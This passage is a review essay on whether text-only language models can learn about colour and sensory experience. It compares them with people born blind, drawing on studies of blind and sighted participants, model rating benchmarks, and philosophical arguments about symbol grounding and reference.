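The same participants then had a minute per word to list its typical features in writing. Blind participants listed about 0.4 fewer perceptible features per animal than sighted participants, and afterwards said they had found animals especially difficult. The totals for the other two categories didn't differ reliably. The groups also mentioned different kinds of features. Blind participants mentioned colour, shine and size less often, and the shapes of objects and the sounds of animals more often. Sighted participants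 named particular colours, such as yellow for lions, but blind participants wrote only that something was "colorful".

In 2013 Alessandro Lenci and colleagues published descriptions of 70 words by 22 Italians blind from birth and 26 sighted Italians, who spoke for a minute about each word. These gave a somewhat different result from the Turkish study. According to Mamus and colleagues, the blind Italians mentioned fewer perceptible features of concrete things and more things associated with them. For a pencil, they were less likely to say that it is cylindrical and more likely to mention paper. The two studies may disagree because speaking freely differs from writing down features on request. Another possible reason is that 18 of the 30 blind participants in the Turkish study could perceive light.

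### Moving from one thought to the next

In *Entropy in Semantic Memory Navigation in Blind and Sighted Individuals*, Toro-Hernández, Lagos and Chaigneau (2026) used 30 of the Italian words to study the order in which ideas came to mind. They reasoned that blind people learn about many concrete things mainly through language, which is also how everyone learns about democracy. If so, describing a penguin and describing democracy should be more alike for blind people than for sighted people.

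They turned each description into a path. An embedding represented everything a person had said up to each point, and the distance between one embedding and the next measured how far the description had jumped. The researchers counted a jump as large if it was at least as long as the median jump in the same description. If p is the share of large jumps, the path's unpredictability, or entropy, is:

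H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Sighted participants had higher entropy for emotions than for animals, fruit and vegetables. Blind participants' entropy varied less between categories, but was high for some concrete things, such as penguins and zebras. Toro-Hernández and colleagues conclude that visual experience affects how people search their memories.

The published analysis puts sighted people's entropy for birds about 25% below blind people's, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. About half of any set of jumps are at least as long as the median, whatever a person says. With six jumps, three count as large, so p is 0.5 and the entropy, H, is 1. With five jumps, the median is one of the jumps, so three count as large and H is 0.97. Unless some jumps are exactly tied, H depends only on the number of jumps and must lie between 0.92 and 1 for any list of three or more features.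 Either the researchers calculated something different from what they described, or the result has another cause.

A 2021 analysis by Canessa and colleagues, which Toro-Hernández and colleagues also review, gives the underlying idea some support. It used the same descriptions to examine how people's production of features changed over the minute. The patterns for abstract and concrete words differed more in sighted people than in blind people.

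### Words with close neighbours

If blind people rely more on language, the way words are distributed in text should affect them more. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues tested this in *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* (2024), using data from an earlier experiment with 21 early-blind and 21 sighted Italians. Participants heard 120 adjectives mixed with made-up words and pressed a key to indicate whether each was real. For each adjective, the researchers averaged its similarity to the five words with the closest embeddings. A high average means many other words occur in nearly the same contexts.

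Both groups were faster to recognise adjectives with close neighbours, and the effect was larger in the blind group. When the average similarity was 0.1 higher, blind participants responded about 3.6% faster and sighted participants about 2.5% faster.

This kind of evidence is useful because participants weren't trying to report what they knew. But the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.047). The main analysis also estimated a single effect for all the adjectives, including abstract ones. If missing sight is the cause, the difference should be greatest for visual adjectives.

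### Two codes for colour

In *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* (2021), the neuroscientist Yanchao Bi argues that the brain stores knowledge in two forms, which could explain how people can share knowledge and still differ in this way. One form derives from the senses and involves the brain areas used for perception. The other derives from language and involves the language network and the upper part of the anterior temporal lobe, a region on the side of the brain near the front. A sighted person would have both forms of knowledge about the colour of a rose, while a person blind from birth would have only the one derived from language.

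*Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) reports one of the main experiments behind the proposal, a comparison of brain activity related to object colours in blind and sighted people. Part of the visual cortex represented these colours only in sighted people, while the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe represented them in both groups. In another experiment, described by Ostarek and Bottini, people judged how alike colour words were. Activity in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related areas of blind people reflected how similar the colours were.

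Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, separated two properties that usually go together, being perceptible and being an object. "Freedom" differs from "cup" in both ways, since nobody can perceive freedom and it isn't an object. A rainbow is an object in the world, but a person born blind can't perceive it. The researchers scanned 12 people born blind and 14 sighted people while they heard such words, and compared "rainbow" with "rain", "red" with "square" and "island" with "beach". The two sets of words were similar in familiarity, emotional content and the age at which people learn them.

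In the blind participants, but not the sighted ones, the upper part of the left anterior temporal lobe responded more to things that blind people can't perceive. In both groups, a neighbouring area towards the side responded more to words like "freedom" than to words like "rainbow", so it seems to respond according to whether a word refers to an object. Alfonso Caramazza, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that a blind person learns about red "the way you and I learn about quarks".

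These experiments show that blind and sighted people's brains handle the same facts partly in different places. They are weaker evidence that the shared code comes from language. Sighted people learn colours both by seeing and by being told, so the shared area could hold abstract knowledge from any source. The pattern also doesn't hold for some visual verbs, such as "sparkle", which, as described earlier, didn't raise activity in sighted people's early visual areas.

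Macaques can see colour but have no language, the reverse of people born blind. In *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) used brain scans and eye tracking to show that macaques know the usual colours of familiar things. This knowledge must come from the senses, so a brain can have a sensory code for colour knowledge without a language-based one.

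In people, language and sensory knowledge may be harder to separate. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025) tested 33 stroke patients, some with damage to the pathways between visual and language areas, and 35 other people on the typical colours of objects. It concludes that the visual cortex needs its connection with the language system to represent this knowledge. Perhaps human brains come to depend on language to organise sensory information, although macaques do this without language.

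### How strongly do people smell a flower?

A text-only model can have at most the code derived from language, and it can't make up for missing sight with touch. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) examined the consequences across 4,442 English words, using existing ratings by thousands of people. Seven of the rating scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, didn't refer to a particular sense or part of the body. Six measured how strongly people experience the thing through each sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of the hands, feet, mouth, head or torso.

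The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini for the same ratings. They asked about "human beings" instead of "you", because questions about "you" produced replies that the models had no bodies. For each scale, they checked whether a model's ratings agreed with individual people's ratings about as well as those people's ratings agreed with one another.

| Kind of scale | Comparisons in which the model did about as well as a person |
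|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense or body part | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 |
| Actions | 2 of 20 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the models did worst on actions because people seldom describe which parts of the body they use, or because knowledge of actions depends more on having a body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, the two models trained only on text, never did as well as a person on the senses or actions. GPT-4, which was also trained on images, did so six times.

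*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), an early version of the study, reports that GPT-3.5's ratings for sight had a correlation of 0.27 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4. GPT-4 improved most on the scales most closely related to sight, which the researchers take as a sign that images helped.

Two other results in the published paper cast doubt on that explanation. Gemini had also trained on images, but had no successes on the senses or actions. DeepSeek-V3, a newer text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so images may have helped GPT-4 but evidently weren't necessary to reach that level.

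### Teaching a model to use the scale

A low score on these ratings may not mean that the model lacks information. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Before this training, the model's ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. Afterward, its ratings of the new words correlated above 0.8 with people's on seven of the 11 scales for senses and actions. The match between its overall similarity structure and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

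The extra training contained no ratings of the new words, so the model must have already encoded much of what it needed to know about them, and learned from the examples how people turn such knowledge into a number. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its answers in English, raising the match from 0.19 to 0.58. Training it on multiple-choice questions about the senses instead hardly improved its ratings, so it had to learn how to use its knowledge to rate words in particular.

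GPT-4o-mini was also trained on images, so the experiment can't show how much a text-only model knows. But even with that training, its original ratings for sight were unrelated to people's, so a similar result from a text-only model is poor evidence that the model lacks information about sight.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a similar discrepancy with abstract words. When 21 models listed the properties of abstract concepts, a task psychologists had given to people, their lists differed greatly from people's in how much they drew on such things as the senses and feelings. The difference was much smaller when the models gave ratings instead. The paper also found components inside two Gemma 3 models that responded to sensory, emotional and social content. The models thus encoded these aspects of meaning but didn't mention them as people do.

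### What images add

The fairest way to measure what images contribute is to compare a text-only model with the same model after further training on images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* did this with two tests. One, described earlier, checks whether a word such as "small" has an embedding closer to "little" than to "big". Training on images brought no clear benefit.

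But this test measures how a model arranges words more than its knowledge of them. Opposites occur in much the same contexts, since a house can be big or small, so their embeddings may be close even in a model that never confuses the two. The simple program word2vec got 68% right and the far more capable Qwen-7B got 61%, but word2vec is unlikely to have more knowledge of the senses.

The other test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin or whether a person's elbows are above their hips when their hands are behind their back. People got 86% right, while guessing would give 25%.

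| Model | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (7 billion parameters) | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2 (7 billion) | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2 (72 billion) | 62.3% | 63.9% |

Images raised scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The larger of the two text-only Qwen2 models scored 13 points higher than the smaller one, so much of the smaller model's shortfall was due to its general weakness rather than a lack of images. Models did worst on questions about shapes, symbols and the body, which often required them to imagine turning or folding something. These questions test reasoning as well as knowledge, so wrong answers don't show that the models lacked the facts.

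### Asking a model to see

A prompt supplies no new information about the world, so if the right prompt improves a model's performance, the model already had the information it needed. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave the text-only model Qwen3 about a thousand picture captions from Wikipedia and asked it to imagine either seeing or hearing what the caption described. The model then wrote a continuation, and they averaged its internal numbers over that text.

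They compared the result with a vision program trained only on images, which had processed the pictures themselves. For each item, they found its ten nearest neighbours among the captions, according to the language model, and among the pictures, according to the vision program. They then computed:

match = shared neighbours / 10

If three of the ten neighbours are the same, the match for that item is 0.3. With a thousand items, the match expected by chance is about 0.01. The researchers averaged the match over all the items, then repeated the process with sound recordings and an audio program.

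Asking the model to see increased its match with the vision program and reduced its match with the audio program. Asking it to hear did the opposite. One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a dish. When the model wasn't asked to see, it wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to see, it described fried rice and an omelette, and the caption's neighbours were other foods.

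The change came from what the model wrote. The instruction didn't help when the researchers measured the model's internal numbers before it had written anything. Removing the sensory words from its continuations reduced the match. Adding random visual words to the captions did too, so the descriptions had to suit the thing described. "Perceive" is therefore too strong a word, because the model wrote a description of the dish from memory, as a well-informed blind person could.

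Asking Qwen3 to imagine the scene had only a small practical benefit. When it answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, the instruction raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1. Such an instruction can help a model use what it knows about omelettes in general, but it can't supply a detail of a particular picture that the caption leaves out.

Writers often mention that pineapples are rough, but they seldom describe which shade of green suggests a lime and which suggests an avocado. Images can supply these details. Mukherjee and colleagues found that images improved a small model's grasp of what fine shades suggest.

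## Does the argument carry over from blind people to text-only models?

People born blind know a good deal about colour, and so do some models that have only read about it. Researchers sometimes treat the first fact as a reason to expect the second. *Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (2024), for example, argues that because blind people understand many visual concepts much as sighted people do, language may be enough to build accurate representations of how things look. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

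1. People born blind understand colour.
2. They learned about it from language.
3. Written text contains the same information.
4. A model that learns to predict text can extract this information.
5. Therefore, a text-only model can understand colour.

The word "understand" has to mean the same thing in the first line of the argument and the last. If it means knowing how colours are arranged, what they suggest and why things have them, then the third and fourth premises lead to the conclusion by themselves, and the argument doesn't need the example of blind people. If it means grasping what "red" refers to, a critic can accept that text is full of information about red and still deny that a model understands the word. In that case the example matters a great deal, because blind people seem to understand the word without ever having seen the colour.

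### What blind people have besides language

Blind people depend on language for what they know about colour, but they hear it while touching things and moving around. When a father tells his blind daughter that the red mug is hot, she may be feeling its heat at that moment. A text-only model receives only the words, with no touch or movement to connect them to.

Touch seems to help blind children learn words. *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* (2026) notes that they have fewer words for things people can see but not touch, such as the moon. It also cites a 2025 study by Campbell and other colleagues, which found that blind and sighted children don't hear systematically different language. Parents therefore don't seem to make up for missing sight by talking differently. Blind children apparently learn from ordinary talk, their other senses and people who respond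 to them. They can also ask questions as they learn, such as whether ideas have a colour, which a model can't do while training on text.

A related objection is that a blind woman's colour words belong to a vocabulary that is otherwise connected to her experience. When she hears that red suggests heat and anger, she has felt both. For a text-only model, "heat" is just another word. The model is like someone trying to solve x + y = z, where every term is unknown, rather than x + 3 = 5, where the known numbers determine x.

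This objection casts serious doubt on whether a model knows what "red" refers to, but little on whether it can learn how colours are related. We can know from x + y = z how three unknowns are related without knowing what any of them is. GloVe's success with verbs of seeing, for example, evidently didn't depend on having experienced what the neighbouring words describe.

People may also be born with some of the knowledge, or with a brain prepared to acquire it. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that learning a word means attaching it to a concept, so the learner needs some concepts before learning any words, and some must therefore be innate. They reject the premise because they think people form many concepts with the help of words. Even if Fodor is right about concepts such as "object" or "cause", an innate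 colour wheel is unlikely. If everyone had one, blind adults should all arrange colours in much the same way, but Marmor's blind students ranged from an excellent grasp of the wheel to almost none.

None of this refutes the second premise for colour. But it means blind people's success can't show that words would have been enough for a learner who had nothing else.

### Why writing contains so much about what people see

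Speakers often leave out what their listeners can perceive. "Pass me the red one" makes sense at a table with one red cup, but a reader who can't see the table learns almost nothing from it. William Merrill and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form, which Xie and Alanwar summarise. In some artificial languages, an expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "3 + 4" does in arithmetic. A program can learn from statements alone to imitate understanding of such a language. If an expression's value can change with its context, as the value of "the red one" does, there may be no program that can do this.

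The result concerns what a learner can guarantee in the worst case, but ordinary writers usually explain the context because their readers aren't there. Writing also contains things that blind children seldom hear, such as picture captions and numerical colour codes. The third premise is therefore not quite true, since the information in text differs from the information in talk and may be more useful to a model.

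Contreras Kallens and Christiansen argue that text is so informative because of how languages change. As each generation learns a language, people keep the words and phrases that are easy to learn and useful for talking about their surroundings. Because these people see, hear and move, their use of words comes to reflect what they perceive. A learner who has only the words can recover some of this perceptual structure, so Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe language as partly "grounded by proxy".

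Colour words provide some evidence for this view. Xie and Alanwar cite research on more than a hundred languages, which found that their colour vocabularies are close to the best possible compromise between having few words to learn and distinguishing shades precisely. Which shades share a name is therefore far from arbitrary, and it depends partly on how people see.

This explains why a text-only model can find something like the colour wheel in text, but it doesn't show that the model resembles a person who uses colour words. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen say that such models capture a community's shared patterns of word use. They compare the models to a theory of airflow, which helps explain why aeroplanes fly but not how engineers design them.

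### How many words it takes

Large models need far more language than people do. Xie and Alanwar's figures of 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20 come to about 4,000 to 55,000 words a day. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) puts the training text of models such as GPT-3 at hundreds of billions of words. Reading 300 billion words at 238 words a minute, a typical speed for non-fiction, would take a person about 2,400 years without a break. Newer models train on much more text. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, or 90,000 tokens for every word in the higher estimate for a 20-year-old.

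This gap doesn't weaken the fourth premise, which is only that a model can extract the information. It matters when researchers treat a model's success as an explanation of how blind people learn. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) adds that models of this kind are implausible accounts of how people acquire language because they lack perception entirely.

The obvious test is to train models on amounts of language that a child could hear. In the 1990s, Martin Redington, Nick Chater and Steven Finch did something close to this with 2.1 million words of speech to children. At the daily rates above, a child would hear that many words in about five weeks to a year and a half. For each of the 1,000 most common words, their program counted how often each of 150 very common words appeared in each of the two positions before it and the two after it, which gave 600 counts per word. When the program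 grouped words with similar counts, the groups closely resembled nouns, verbs and other parts of speech.

Some of the smaller groups in this work also made sense. One contained only foods and "playdough". As Contreras Kallens and Christiansen point out, small children often eat playdough, so parents talk about it much as they talk about food. The program had learned something true about how parents use the word, but a child who had tasted playdough would probably put it in a different group.

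More recent models have learned from even narrower sources. In 2023, Wentao Wang and colleagues trained a model on the language a single child heard, and its words formed similar groups. Zhu and colleagues' models, which learned from about 10 million tokens of speech to children, used sentence structure to learn verbs such as "see".

These studies show that the amount of language a child encounters contains a lot of information about kinds of words. None tested whether it also contains the arrangement of colours. The results on colour come from models trained on more text. BERT, for example, was trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, roughly eight times the higher estimate for a 20-year-old, and went through them about 40 times. A better experiment would be to train a model on what blind children hear and read, then give it Marmor's 36 pairs of colours. If it produced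 a colour wheel, ordinary language would be enough to explain what her best students knew. If it didn't, the students must have had some advantage over the model, such as their other senses or a better way of learning.

### Going round in a dictionary

A critic can accept everything so far and still say that a model doesn't understand colour, because it has never connected the word "red" with anything red. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this general difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would have the same problem, because every definition would be made up of other words they didn't understand.

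Contreras Kallens and Christiansen describe the same experience with word embeddings. Someone who wants to know what "cat" means finds that the nearest word is "cats". The words nearest to "cats" include "felines", whose nearest words include "cats" again. Harnad called this a merry-go-round. He thought a system could get off it only if some of its symbols were connected to sensory input.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. It may keep up a conversation about coconuts, but it doesn't know which of the objects around it is a coconut.

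Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail if someone asked it how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so this part of the story now counts against Bender and Koller's argument. The octopus's failure to pick out a coconut is harder to dismiss. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, Lake and Murphy (2021) argue that people's words are connected to concepts, which are connected to the world through perception and action. "Watch out for that car!" is useful only to someone who can tell which thing to avoid. Lake and Murphy accept that language models are fairly good at judging which words are similar, but think this is a small part of what people do with words.

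If critics hold that nobody can understand a word without perceiving what it refers to, they must conclude that people born blind don't understand "red", which few people would accept. They can reply that the rest of a blind person's vocabulary is connected to experience, and that this is enough to give meaning to the few words that aren't. That may be true, but it is a weaker principle than the one they started with. They then have to say how many connections a vocabulary needs, and why the connections can't pass through other people.

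### Meaning from relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends mainly on reference. One of their examples is the postage stamp. A country could have stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see or stamps that exist only online. People would recognise all of these as stamps, although they had never imagined them. What makes something a stamp is its relation to letters, payment and delivery. Philosophers call this a word's conceptual role. Physics offers a similar case in the equation:

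force = mass × acceleration

Most people who learn this equation can't say what force ultimately is. They still understand something about it, because they know how it relates to mass and acceleration.

Piantadosi and Hill think that text can reveal such relations because people's concepts shaped the text, just as an astronomer can learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity caused them. They treat reference as one part of a word's role, and one that matters for some words but not others. People had a concept of water before anyone knew its chemical composition, and chemistry made that concept richer. On this view, a text-only model has part of the meaning of "red", and adding a camera would give it more.

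The theory is persuasive for "treaty" and "postage stamp" but less so for "red", since much of what sighted people mean by "red" seems to be the colour itself. Relations also leave open which colour the word names, as the example of the turned colour wheel showed. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that two sets of things are very easy to match up if nothing restricts the matching. Eleven colour words could stand for 11 colours, but they could equally stand for the 11 players in a football team, with suitable relations among the players. They conclude that a model wouldn't refer to colours just because its colour words were arranged exactly like colours.

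### Reference through other people

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can refer to things in another way. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the important one is reference, the link between a representation and what it is about. Linking a word to a mental image isn't enough, because something must also make the image represent a particular thing.

One account draws on theories of how brain states come to be about things, and sets two conditions for a state to represent something. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. Smoke meets this condition but doesn't represent fire, because smoke can't be mistaken. Second, the state must exist because carrying that information helped the system to succeed. This history gives the state a function, which it can fail to perform. For example,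 cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges because detecting edges helped animals to survive, so a cell that fires when there is no edge is mistaken.

A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly. People see bananas and write about them, and the model learns from what they write. Most people come to think about enriched uranium in the same way, without ever encountering it. The second condition is harder to meet, because a model is originally trained to predict words. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, in which people rate its answers partly for truth. This training selects for internal states that help the model give true answers. A chatbot that later answers that bananas are purple has failed at a task that depends on the actual color of bananas as well as on words.

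One weakness in this account is that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so training may select for convincing them rather than for being right. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a representation may often be wrong and still have the function of being right, just as an animal's alarm response has the function of detecting predators even if it often occurs when none are there. But this doesn't settle whether training gives the model the function of being right or of convincing raters. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that reference is the relevant kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

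Another question is how much the account would establish if it succeeded. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what a model gains from reference if reference isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming models understand anything. In a later post about their paper, they add that a model's representations may not match human concepts at all. A state that seems to represent red might represent something closer to "what writers call red", which would usually produce the same sentences.

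In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether a being that had never sensed anything could think. He imagines one that does arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. He finds no contradiction in this, and no good theory that rules it out. He adds that if the being could also exchange messages, it could learn about Barack Obama much as people learn about strangers from newspapers, and so come to think about him.

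Chalmers says, however, that a being without senses couldn't fully possess the concept of red. It could still use the word by relying on people who have seen the colour, or it could know where red belongs among the other colours. He argues only that a lack of senses is no reason to deny that language models think, not that they do think.

His position fits blind people well. They rely on sighted people for what "red" refers to, and many know how red relates to other colours. The remaining disagreement is about whether a model can rely on other speakers in the same way. A blind person intends to use "red" as everyone else does and can ask when in doubt, but it isn't clear that a model intends anything. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in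 some non-trivial sense.

### Helen Keller and the water pump

The American writer Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, argues that a computer could come to understand language the way she did. His title refers to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives notes in Chinese. A rule book tells him which characters to send back, and his replies make sense to Chinese readers. Searle concludes that following rules for handling symbols isn't enough for understanding.

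Rapaport thinks Keller was once in a similar position. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, spelled words into her hand for weeks before Keller understood what the spelling was for. That happened in 1887, when Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller credited her success mainly to learning that everything has a name.

In Rapaport's explanation, words and things at first seem to be two separate sets, linked by meaning. But a mind can't contain water, so it must link the word to its own representation of water. Since the word and the representation are both in the mind, the link between them is much like the relation between two words. Rapaport therefore thinks that relations among symbols are enough for meaning. To the objection that this leaves the mind as closed as Harnad's dictionary, he replies that the brain really is closed in this way, because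 everything that reaches it from outside arrives as the firing of neurons.

Keller is difficult to compare with a text-only model because her representation of water didn't come from words alone. Chalmers points out that she had touch, smell and taste, and that she wasn't born deaf or blind. At the pump, she felt the water on one hand and the spelled word on the other. The flowing water caused her sensation whether or not anyone was spelling, while a text-only model receives only what someone has written. This difference remains even if touch just gave Keller more symbols, as Rapaport could say, since he thinks symbols are all that any mind receives.

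So even if Rapaport is right that meaning consists of links inside the mind, Keller had two kinds of thing to link. Her life shows that a person can learn a language superbly without using sight or hearing to do so. It provides no evidence about a learner without any senses. (Rapaport has defended his reading of her case against other critics. Jason Ford objected that Keller was never in a Chinese Room, and Rapaport (2010), in *Yes, She Was!*, replied that Ford had misunderstood him.)

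### Mary leaves the room

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from books and a black-and-white screen. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn what it is like to see red, and he concluded that the facts she already knew had left something out.

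*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) uses Mary to support the view that training on text alone leaves out part of what people know. But Mary isn't much like a model, because she can see, though only in black and white, and knows far more about colour than any person or model. The nearest real case to Mary may be Shepard and Cooper's rod monochromat, whose roughly normal judgments of colour names gave no sign that experience of hue was missing.

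Chalmers argues that this might hold for every such task. If Mary were an ordinary human, she might find some questions easier after leaving the room. But if she reasoned perfectly, he thinks she could probably have answered them all from what she already knew. Seeing red would then give her a new experience and a new concept, but it wouldn't let her answer any question she couldn't answer before.

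If that is right, written tests can't measure what Mary lacks. A model that wrongly rates red as closer to green than to orange is missing facts or reasoning badly, because a Mary with complete knowledge and perfect reasoning would answer correctly without having seen any of these colours. So what Mary lacks can't explain a model's low scores. A perfect score also wouldn't show that a model knows what red looks like, or that it has any ideas at all.

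Mary and blind people are also poor guides to models in one respect. A program can write out the numbers that make up a digital picture as text, and a capable text-only model could then work out, for example, that most of the picture is red. A person doesn't gain sight by hearing those numbers read aloud. But Chalmers notes that a model that accepts images also receives them as numbers, and may process them in much the same way as text. He tentatively suggests that the text-only model's handling of the numbers could count as a kind of sensing. He leaves the question open, but because of this possibility, it may be less clear what "has never seen" means for a model than for a person.

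### Sight is unnecessary, but is text enough?

The original argument fails because it treats blind people as if they had learned from words alone, which no blind person has. What blind people know also doesn't reliably predict what models will know. Blind people can feel shapes, so models may not know shapes as well as they do. Many of Kim and colleagues' blind participants were poor at naming the colours of things, yet the largest version of GPT-3 usually got them right.

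A weaker argument does carry over to models. If people born blind know something about colour, then sight isn't necessary for knowing it, so the fact that a model has never seen doesn't show that it lacks that knowledge. Researchers can find out whether text is sufficient only by testing models trained on text alone. The comparison with blind people doesn't settle what a model's words refer to, but anyone who accepts that a blind woman's "red" refers to red, and denies that a model's does, needs to point to some difference between them other than sight. The most plausible candidates are her sense of touch and her intention to speak as others do.
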